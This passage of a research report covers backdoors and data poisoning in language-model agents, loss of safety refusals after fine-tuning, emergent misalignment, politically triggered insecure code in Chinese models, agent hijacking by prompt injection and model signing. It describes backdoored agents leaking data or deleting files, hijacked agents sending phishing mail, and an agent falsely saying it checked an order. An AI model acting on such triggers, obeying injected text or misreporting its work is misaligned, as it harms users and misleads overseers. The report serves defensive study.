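The sum on the right is a *singular value decomposition*, which splits the change into simple pieces, each with a strength $\sigma_i$ and a pair of directions $u_i$ and $v_i$. A few of the strongest pieces usually account for most of the change. The detector runs the model on harmless examples, records how strongly the model's internal activity aligns with those directions, and flags any later task where the alignment falls outside the normal range.

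The method caught every attack on both benchmarks. It also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena.

The false alarms came from the examples that defined "normal". On τ-Bench these were mostly general tool use, so an ordinary request to an airline looked abnormal. On WebArena they were 10,000 harmless traces from the same websites, but this did not help. A better sample might, though it would have to closely match everything the agent was going to do. The subtraction also requires a copy of the weights from before the tampering, which someone who downloaded an already compromised model may not have.

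### Removing a backdoor on purpose

The attacker's policy is much easier to remove if the builder knows the trigger. The builder can add the trigger to training examples that show the right action, so that following the attacker's policy increases the loss. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) instead edits the weights directly and doesn't need a clean copy of the model, but it also assumes that the defender knows the trigger and how the attacker inserts it. It could therefore be useful only after a scanner has recovered the trigger.

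Several methods for unknown triggers rely on planting another backdoor. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, report that when they trained known backdoors into a compromised model, the old and new backdoors came to produce similar internal activity. They then trained the model to answer normally when the known triggers appeared, which also weakened the unknown backdoor. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within 0.5% of the original.

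This method needs no knowledge of the trigger, but it needs access to the weights and assumes that the unknown backdoor will cluster with the planted ones. An attacker who had read the paper would have a reason to design a backdoor that doesn't. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) relies on a narrower similarity, between backdoors with the same objective, so the defender may have to guess what the attacker wanted. For example, a dummy that makes a model write insults might do little against a backdoor that leaks addresses.

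In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on agents that use tools. They planted a backdoor in Qwen3 8B that made it take an action such as deleting a file or transferring money. They then planted a second backdoor, with a trigger they treated as the defender's own, and afterward trained the agent to behave properly when that trigger appeared.

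Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. About 15% survived intact and 10% survived in part. In the remaining 19%, the original trigger still worked but now set off the second backdoor's action, which could cause harm if the defender had chosen that action carelessly.

The final stage removed nearly all the remaining backdoors. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when Huang and colleagues trained the agent simply to carry on with its task, but in only 14 of 18 when they trained it to mention the second trigger and decline the harmful action. Several backdoors planted together were harder to remove. The second backdoor alone removed only 36% of them, although the final stage still removed 19 of 21.

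These results are much better than those Boisvert and colleagues got from clean fine-tuning, but they come from one model and one set of test tasks. Removal may also be less complete than the success rates suggest. Huang and colleagues found signs in a treated model's internal activity that it still recognised the original trigger, even though it no longer acted on the trigger. Later training might conceivably restore the behaviour.

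The results of these methods, except those that start from a known trigger, are hard to check in practice. The researchers could measure success because they had planted the backdoor themselves. The retailer doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor, so it couldn't tell whether the treatment had removed one. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that removal by retraining is expensive and often needs adjusting for each model.

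### How harmless data weakens safeguards

Fine-tuning on clean data can also damage things that the builder wanted to keep. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary data can undo part of this training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday questions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful responses (as described in Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*).

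Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, studied the effect in two newer models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They used versions of Alpaca and Dolly without any safety-related questions, saved 150 fine-tuned versions, and gave them 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made both models comply substantially more often with both datasets.

To test whether the damage came from the content of the data or from the fine-tuning process, the researchers had the Llama model answer the datasets' questions and then trained it on its own answers. Compliance with unsafe requests rose far less than it had with the original answers, and with the Dolly questions it even fell at first. The process alone therefore does little damage, and most of the damage comes from learning to answer in a way that is new to the model.

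One explanation, based on research summarised in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and depends on a small share of the weights. A language model writes each word to fit the words before it, so an opening such as "I can't" or "Here is" tends to determine whether the rest of the answer refuses or helps. If every example in a fine-tuning dataset opens helpfully, training on it could make the model open its answers to harmful requests the same way.

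The size of the loss varies widely. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for measuring and repairing this damage, fine-tuned four models on harmless data from up to five subjects. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests before fine-tuning, averaged over seven tests, and the change in percentage points afterwards.

| Base model | Refusals before (%) | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
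|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1 | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5 | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 3B refused between 13.6% and 72.5% of harmful requests, depending only on which harmless dataset it was trained on. The dataset's subject doesn't predict the damage, since training on code severely weakened Llama's safeguards but barely affected Qwen3 4B's. Each figure comes from a single run with one training recipe, so small differences mean little, but a drop of 64.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

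The findings in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* should probably worry the furniture retailer most, because the paper's data closely resembles the retailer's. The paper fine-tuned several open models on 5,000 real pairs of customer support messages about bookings. On average, the share of unsafe requests that the models firmly refused fell from 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst when the messages contained personal information, which gives the retailer another reason to remove names and addresses before training.

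Ordinary data does not always do this much harm. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found only a modest effect from it, but also showed that someone can construct harmless-looking data that weakens refusals a great deal.

A builder can restore some of the refusals lost in fine-tuning. In one *SafeTune* case, training a clinical assistant on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors cut its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 87% to 57.5%. A patch to the weights, which took a few seconds to compute, raised the rate to 72% without lowering the model's score on medical exam questions. In a separate run, a different patch meant to increase refusals, applied at full strength, instead reduced them to 13.5% and lowered the exam score to 20.7%.

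All these tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is only part of what makes an agent safe. For example, the *SafeTune* experiments did not cover prompt injection, which an agent that reads customers' mail will also face.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A model with weakened safeguards still needs someone to ask it for something harmful, whereas a misaligned model gives harmful answers even to innocent questions. Cloud and colleagues' teacher model became misaligned after they trained it on insecure code. Researchers call this effect of narrow training *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 in GPT-4o, which sometimes recommended violence or called for the end of humanity after training on insecure code.

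Researchers have since produced the effect with incorrect advice on various subjects, with reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating, and with data in which each example looked innocent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect strictly. Fine-tuning must have caused the increase in bad behaviour, both the question and the harmful content of the answer must lie outside the subject of the training data, and the model must not simply have become less capable. By this definition, a model that gives more bad medical advice after being trained on bad medical advice does not count.

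Researchers have not agreed on why the behaviour spreads so far. One theory is that a model has already learned from its pretraining text how a malicious character behaves, and that narrow training on bad examples strengthens that character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides evidence for this from a test that blocked a small set of directions in a model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning. These directions seemed to represent such a character. Blocking them reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding activity along the original set of directions also made the model misaligned without any fine-tuning.

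Another theory, which *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes to Soligo and colleagues, is that training makes a model bad in general because this is easier to learn than being bad only at code while staying good at everything else. The broad change may be a simpler one to make to the weights. This theory is compatible with the first, since a ready-made malicious character would be one reason the broad change is easy.

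Some researchers doubt that the evidence on emergent misalignment is as solid as it looks. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier studies had reported that a little good data could quickly reverse it, but this effect mostly disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for differences in answer length. Domingues and colleagues point out that many studies test models on about fifty questions or fewer, and that the results depend on which model grades the answers and what score counts as misaligned.

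Their own test is much larger, with 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They used it on eight open-weight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often behaved badly in quite different ways. Comparison models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no emergent misalignment.

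That last result is reassuring for a builder whose data is clean, but data can be bad even if nobody has poisoned it. *Knowingly Wrong* builds on an earlier finding that training on maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more inclined to malice. If the retailer's teacher model sometimes took shortcuts, such as telling a customer it had checked an order when it hadn't, the traces would contain examples of dishonesty. Nobody has measured how many such examples an agent can safely learn from.

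Attempts to fix the problem can also hide it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies. One mixes good data into the bad, and another fine-tunes the model on good data afterwards. In the third, *inoculation prompting*, the training examples include an instruction to behave badly, so that the model associates the bad behaviour with that instruction and not with its work in general. All three remedies seemed to work in standard tests. But the models were still broadly misaligned when prompts contained certain cues, such as features resembling the original training data, and these cues were hard to predict. A builder who tries to fix a misaligned model may therefore create something very like a backdoor, even without an attacker.

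### Does a base model's safety evaluation carry over?

The safety evaluation that developers often publish with a new model may not hold for models fine-tuned from it. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that harmless fine-tuning caused large changes in safety test results. Often the same model improved on some tests and got worse on others.

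Evidence from medicine shows that fine-tuning can make a model either more or less safe, so a builder can't treat the base model's safety score as an upper limit. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Seven of the 14 medical models they tested broke medical ethics less often than their general-purpose counterparts. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. The larger version of MedGemma was safer than its counterpart, but the smaller one was less safe.

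Other comparisons of medical models have found that fine-tuning only reduced safety. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese conversations, fine-tuning lowered the safety score of Qwen3 8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of Qwen3 32B from 6.40 to 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that a medical version of Qwen3 8B did worse than the original on every aspect of safety tested.

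The starting points may explain part of the disagreement. Most of the medical models in Nakao and Takemoto's comparison descend from Llama, and the Llama models in their study broke the rules in 80.7% of cases on average. A model that already obeys four out of five harmful instructions has much more room to improve than to get worse. Some builders also set out to improve safety. In the *SafeTune* experiments, one repair method raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate to 96.7%, compared with 77.5% after training on maths and 80.3% before it.

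A safety evaluation of the base model, good or bad, doesn't show whether its descendant is safe. The base model is still worth studying. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on individual test questions before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how it would answer them afterwards. But this research method requires looking inside the model, and a published safety score doesn't contain that information.

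The builder therefore has to test the exact model that will go into service. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning with only the random numbers changed, one version of Llama 3.2 1B complied with 73% of unsafe requests and another with 82%. A retailer that retrains its agent every month on the same kind of data can't assume that last month's test result still holds. The language of the test matters too. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, which covered nine languages, compliance with unsafe prompts rose as much as fourfold in some settings, and scores for general ability did not reveal the increase.

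Safety tests also have to suit the model's job. *SafeTune* describes an assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 lending decisions to judge loan applications. Fine-tuning improved its decisions and only slightly reduced its refusals on general safety tests, from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts that invited it to discriminate, its refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of its answers that cited characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The original model already did badly on these prompts, but a lender that repeated only the general tests would not have seen that fine-tuning made it worse.

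## Have hidden behaviours been found in models people use?

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, but anyone testing a company's released model can only guess which cues might change its behaviour and try them.

Several groups have tested popular Chinese open-weight models for hidden behaviours. Some found that the models wrote less secure code for certain users, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the developer of a widely used model planted a backdoor in it. A difference in code quality could be sabotage or a side effect of training for another purpose, such as political censorship. The model may also be bad at writing secure code for everyone, with some users' code looking worse by chance.

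### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported the best-known finding in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so filters on DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the answers.

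The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They told each model that it was a code-generating assistant and usually added whom the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet, though this had no bearing on the task. They tried 121 variants of the instruction with every task, five times each, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model, or 250 per variant. Another language model graded the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person also graded 85 of the answers as a check, and measured against those grades, the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

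DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a Llama model on R1's answers. It often showed the same biases more strongly, so a builder who avoided R1 could still have got them by using a model distilled from it.

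### How much of this could be chance?

Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the two rates of vulnerable code and $n$ the number of answers behind each. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.19\times 0.81+0.272\times 0.728}{250}}\approx 0.0375.$$

The observed difference is about 2.2 times this, and chance alone would produce one that large about 3% of the time. That would be fair evidence from a single comparison. But with 121 variants there are 120 possible comparisons with the plain prompt, so three or four differences of this size, in one direction or the other, would be unsurprising even if the additions had no effect. (The answers aren't really independent, since they are five attempts at each of 50 tasks, so this is only a rough guide.)

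CrowdStrike reports that several variants of the prompt gave significantly different results from the plain version, including those that mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Differences across several politically related variants would be much more convincing than one high figure, but CrowdStrike did not publish the rate for each variant. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking out a particularly bad result.

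Some of the missing figures are in Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which covers an earlier release of CrowdStrike's results through the *Washington Post*. Code for an industrial control system was flawed 22.8% of the time when the prompt named no group. If both releases used the same data, nearly half of the rise to 27.2% came from mentioning a control system. The remaining 4.4 points, which would be the effect of mentioning Tibet, are only slightly more than one standard error.

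The earlier release also included a much higher figure, with flaws in 42.1% of the code written for the Islamic State. The model refused 61% of these requests, which left fewer answers to grade, but the rate is still hard to explain by chance. However, developers everywhere have reason to train their models not to help the Islamic State, so the largest published effect is weak evidence of anything specific to Chinese politics.

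CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, which then affected its code. That would be a case of emergent misalignment. Tom's Hardware reports another possible explanation, that the model's training data contained far more good code from the United States than from Tibet. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause. FDD (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, nevertheless presented the finding as highlighting threats of Chinese influence and cyber espionage.

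### A failed replication and a null result

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, LessWrong user gersonkroiz reports trying to reproduce the result in four ways. The first followed CrowdStrike's method with two of its sensitive phrases and a control, on 20 tasks with five attempts each. The second used simpler yes-or-no questions about particular flaws for the grading model. The third tested whether the phrases made the model worse at programming generally, and the fourth used 282 samples from an existing security test that checks code with fixed rules instead of a language model. None showed a noticeable difference.

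This result is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than it may seem. With 100 answers per prompt, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only about 28% of the time. With 282 answers, the chance would still be only about 64%, and an 80% chance would take roughly 410 per prompt, more than the 250 CrowdStrike itself used. The replication's grader also judged 85% of the code vulnerable with no sensitive phrase at all, which left little room for a phrase to raise the rate. A commenter who read some of the code agreed that it was very insecure, so the two groups probably used different tasks or standards. The replicators acknowledge in their post that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details.

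Small changes to a prompt can affect the security of the code a model writes, even when they have no political content. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) found this with typos and paraphrases in a group of open models that included Chinese and American ones. A study of politically sensitive phrases therefore needs to compare them with many neutral changes, because a single plain prompt doesn't show how much the results vary without those phrases.

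*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) illustrates that variation. It tested whether two American models wrote different code for users with different demographic profiles. In 16,117 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a security scanner flagged 916 issues, nearly all of low severity. There were 48 issues when no profile was given, and between 34 and 71 for each profile. The highest count was 48% above the no-profile count, a larger relative increase than CrowdStrike's headline figure. Even so, the study found no systematic link between profile and security.

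### Booz Allen's test of five models

In May 2026, the American consultancy Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt described the user as working for the US government. Booz Allen also measured how often the models refused to write software for imaginary US government projects that Beijing would dislike, such as a platform for Chinese dissidents to report wrongdoing to the FBI.

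| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government user | Refusals of China-related projects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

The main report mentions more than 2,800 trials, while the technical appendix says Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. Booz Allen attributes the unscored runs to refusals, although the five models refused only 35% of requests on average even on the projects meant to provoke refusals. The scored runs come to about 200 per model, or seven or eight for each of the study's 27 descriptions of the user if spread evenly. Booz Allen repeated some key tests up to 15 times, so its main comparison may have had more runs, but the appendix doesn't give the number behind each percentage. Without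 that number, the 5% rise for DeepSeek means very little and the 20% rise for MiniMax may not mean much either, though Qwen's 130% rise is harder to dismiss.

Some of the appendix is also inconsistent. It states that every Chinese vendor refused the China-related projects and accepted matching ones about Russia "in all cases", but the table shows that DeepSeek refused only 8% of the China-related ones. The longer user descriptions also mix identity with instructions. The one for an American defence contractor includes an instruction to meet strict security standards, while the neutral one does not mention security. That instruction should make the contractor's code safer, so it can't easily explain worse code, but it makes the cause of any difference hard to identify.

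The study's conclusions about country of origin rest on a single American model, Claude, which is a closed commercial product. An American open-weight model would have made a fairer comparison, since the Chinese models might differ from Claude because of their price, size or developer rather than their origin. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* also points out that Kimi, a Chinese model, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of all five models, including Claude.

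Booz Allen also has a commercial interest, because it sells AI evaluation and technology services to the US government. Its report recommends banning the Chinese models from government work and describes the firm's investment in tools for testing foreign models. This is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests, though it doesn't make the results wrong. The report says that the models did not insert backdoors into the code, and that Booz Allen has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

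Two outside experts commented on the study to Fox News. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London thought the prompts were unnatural, since a real official would be unlikely to tell the model who they work for. He also said that Booz Allen had not published enough evidence to support its claims about causes or about Chinese models as a class. Lennart Heim, a former RAND researcher, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these triggers. He suggested that the insecure code was a side effect of fine-tuning models to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, and that the difference was probably not large in practice.

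Heim also responded to Olejnik's point about unnatural prompts. An agent reads a lot of text that its user never types, so a cue can reach the model even if nobody mentions it in a prompt. For example, a licence notice at the top of a file can reveal which agency owns the code.

The two companies' findings don't fit together well. In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients. Booz Allen tested a later DeepSeek model and described the client as a government agency, so the results don't strictly conflict. But they make a general policy of sabotaging American users less likely.

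### Censorship as a cue-dependent behaviour

The evidence that these models refuse politically sensitive requests is much firmer. In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for the Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. Sometimes it planned the task in detail in its reasoning, which users can read, and then refused in one line. CrowdStrike was running the raw weights, so the refusals had to come from the weights.

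The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, found that the language of a question can act as a cue. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points about 26% of the time when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English.

Formally, this censorship closely resembles a backdoor, since the model follows one policy when a cue is present and another when it isn't. The formula for a backdoored agent doesn't include who wanted the behaviour or whether they hid it. Few people would call the censorship a backdoor, because it is widely known that Chinese models censor political topics and Chinese law requires it. But a builder who tested a model only in English could still miss most of it.

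Such behaviour can also arise without the developer wanting it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) present six studies in *State media control influences large language models* showing that governments' control of the media affects what models write, because the models learn from text that those governments have shaped. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Their American developers presumably did not want this.

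Booz Allen recorded one case that may show how a political or safety rule could affect code. When a user asked for air-defence software, MiniMax wrote in its reasoning that its instructions prohibited military work, then produced the software anyway. The code had more faults than usual, including references to six software libraries that don't exist. A model trained to refuse a request may do the work poorly when it complies. One example can't establish this, but MiniMax and Qwen, which refused most often, also had the two largest increases in vulnerabilities.

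### Agents that are easy to hijack

A model can be dangerous without responding to any secret cue. CAISI has tested how well agents resist *agent hijacking*, its term for prompt injection. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that agents built on the most secure of three DeepSeek models were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

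The announcement doesn't give the rates behind the ratio, which could be 60% against 5% or 12% against 1%. CAISI is part of a US government that wanted American models to win, and the announcement quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

In July 2026, however, CAISI published a result that favoured a Chinese model. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used 31 publicly known attacks and four malicious tasks, with the instructions delivered in emails, calendar events or documents. For each model and each combination of task and delivery method, the testers used the attack that had worked best in preliminary trials. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

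CAISI then used an automated system to devise new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The test covered one malicious task and one way of delivering it, and CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

The perfect score against known attacks should carry less weight than the test with new ones. In earlier work, CAISI found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted old attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks written specifically for it succeeded far more often. In July 2026, the security company F5 ranked GLM-5.2 low on its index of resistance to prompt attacks, with a score of 46.58, compared with 81.13 for the Chinese model Qwen3.5 and 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. F5's index also counts attempts to get harmful answers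 from a model, which may explain some of the disagreement between the tests.

A model that obeys instructions in a customer's email is dangerous for the furniture retailer, whether or not anyone intended it to be. Testers can check for this behaviour without knowing a secret trigger, but a hijacking test can't show what caused it. Boisvert and colleagues made student models far more obedient to hostile text by training them on poisoned traces, and a model like that would fail the test in much the same way as one whose developer had neglected security.

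### Has anyone confirmed a deliberate backdoor?

No one seems to have found hidden behaviours in a widely used model. As of July 2026, Semgrep had found no public evidence of deliberate poisoning. In August 2026, Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* summarised a similar finding by Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that the security company HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 in detail and found no sign of backdoors specific to any country.

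There is plenty of research on what such an attack could do. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, describe how poisoned datasets and models can lead to malicious activity by coding agents, including running an attacker's code. As Matsuoka warned, though, such demonstrations are not evidence that any particular released model is malicious. (Hostile code packed into a model's file is a separate problem, because it needn't affect what the model has learned.)

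How reassuring the absence of confirmed cases is depends on how likely a search would be to find a backdoor. Suppose a buyer thinks that a model has a backdoor with probability $p$, and that a search would find it with probability $d$ and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

If $p$ is 1%, finding nothing with a search that catches nine in ten backdoors would lower it to about 0.1%, but with a search that catches one in ten, it would fall only to 0.9%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows $d$ for backdoors with unknown triggers. Semgrep argues that there is no reliable way to find such backdoors, particularly if the attacker has aimed them at one user.

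The value of $d$ also depends on the kind of backdoor. If a common word made a popular model leak data, some of its many users would probably have noticed by now. Security companies have also examined Chinese models closely, and would have good reason to publish any deliberate backdoor they found. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore reasonable evidence against crude backdoors with common triggers, but almost no evidence against a backdoor triggered by something as specific as the name of a particular company's internal server.

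### Telling sabotage from a side effect

Better experiments could fairly easily rule out chance and general weakness. A tester would choose the sensitive phrases in advance, compare them with many neutral phrases of similar length, and collect several hundred answers for each. If code for a local restaurant came out as badly as code for a federal agency, mentioning the agency could not be the cause. Booz Allen included four neutral cases, among them a restaurant and a football fan club, but its published results compare the government prompt only with a plain one.

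If the harm is a side effect of political training, it should extend to other groups the model has learned to dislike, and the flaws should be of many kinds. CrowdStrike's high figure for the Islamic State fits this explanation. The replication attempt offers a little more support, since DeepSeek-R1 kept solving larger programming problems for a company promoting the Falun Gong and began refusing only when the prompt called the group terrorist.

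A direct test would be to fine-tune a clean model on political censorship alone, with no code in the data, and see whether it then wrote worse code for the censored groups. Someone could also train the censorship out of a model that already shows the effect. If its code then became secure again, the censorship and the insecure code would probably share a cause. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute says that removing the censorship this way is possible, according to Shopifreaks. Neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen reports such an experiment.

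A deliberate backdoor would probably look different from anything found so far. Once Boisvert and colleagues had trained agents on enough poisoned data, the agents leaked data on more than 97% of triggered tasks, always through the same kind of tool call. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about eight more vulnerable programs per hundred when the prompt mentioned a control system in Tibet. An attacker couldn't predict which programs would be vulnerable or what flaws they would have, so the behaviour would be a poor way to break into a system.

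A careful saboteur might still prefer a weak effect, because it is easy to deny. Behavioural tests cannot rule this out, because a model deliberately trained to be slightly worse for some users could give the same answers as one that became so by accident. Proof of intent would have to come from training examples that pair a particular user with insecure code, from internal documents, or from someone who worked on the model. Outsiders usually have only the weights and whatever the publisher chooses to disclose about their origin.

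## Can a builder know where a set of weights came from?

If a publisher has signed a set of weights, a builder can find out who published them and whether anyone has altered the files since. It is harder to learn which model the publisher started from. The builder can rely on the publisher's own account of where the weights came from, or run a statistical test against a suspected parent model.

### How a signature on a model works

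The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The software then lists the name and hash of each file in a *manifest*. For files $f_1,\dots,f_k$ and hash function $H$, the manifest is

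$$m=\big((\text{name}_1,H(f_1)),\dots,(\text{name}_k,H(f_k))\big).$$

Next, the publisher signs the manifest with a *private key*, a secret number paired with a *public key* that anyone may hold. The signature is a number calculated from $m$ and the private key. Only the holder of the private key can make a signature that fits this exact manifest, but anyone with the public key can check that it fits.

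An engineer who downloads the model hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature. If an attacker has changed even one byte of the weights, the hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but couldn't sign the altered manifest without the private key.

The engineer also has to know whose key it is. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, ties keys to login accounts. As *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains, the publisher logs in and receives a short-lived key, and a public log records the signature. The publisher therefore has no permanent key to lose. The engineer must still specify which account should have signed, because an impostor can make a valid signature with their own account. IBM, for example, gives users of its Granite models the IBM address to check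 for.

IBM still calls this feature experimental. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also worked with Kaggle, Google's model hub, on a prototype that signs models automatically on upload.

Fewer people seem to check signatures than make them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that companies still had to set up their servers by hand to verify a model on download. OpenSSF recommends checking the signature every time someone uses the model, including as the starting point for another model. For the furniture retailer, that means checking just before fine-tuning.

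### A backdoored model that passes every check

Suppose a developer called Alder unknowingly trains a base model on poisoned data, and the model learns a backdoor. Alder's software hashes the finished files, an employee logs in and signs the manifest, and the public log records the signature. The retailer's engineer downloads the model, specifies Alder's account as the expected signer, and sees the message "Verification succeeded".

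The check worked correctly. The files did come from Alder, and nobody has changed them since. But the backdoor was already in the weights when Alder's software computed the first hash, so the signature covers it too. If someone removed the backdoor from the retailer's copy, that copy would fail the check. The check would also pass if Alder had planted the backdoor on purpose.

A signature can therefore protect the retailer from a stranger's doctored copy, but it isn't evidence about how the model behaves. It also protects only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign the weights but not the templates and configuration files, which people keep editing afterwards. An attacker could change what the model does by editing only the chat template, leaving the signed weights untouched. Signing the whole release and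 verifying all of it when the model runs would prevent the attack the paper describes.

### Compressed copies

Fine-tuning or quantising a model creates new files, which the original signature doesn't cover. Whoever made the change can sign the new files, but a dishonest middleman can also put a valid signature on a doctored copy.

One way to check a middleman is to repeat the compression and see whether it produces the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders could do this for 198 of the most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. None recorded everything needed. Only 19 descriptions named the version of the compression tool, and none described the computing environment in which the publisher ran it.

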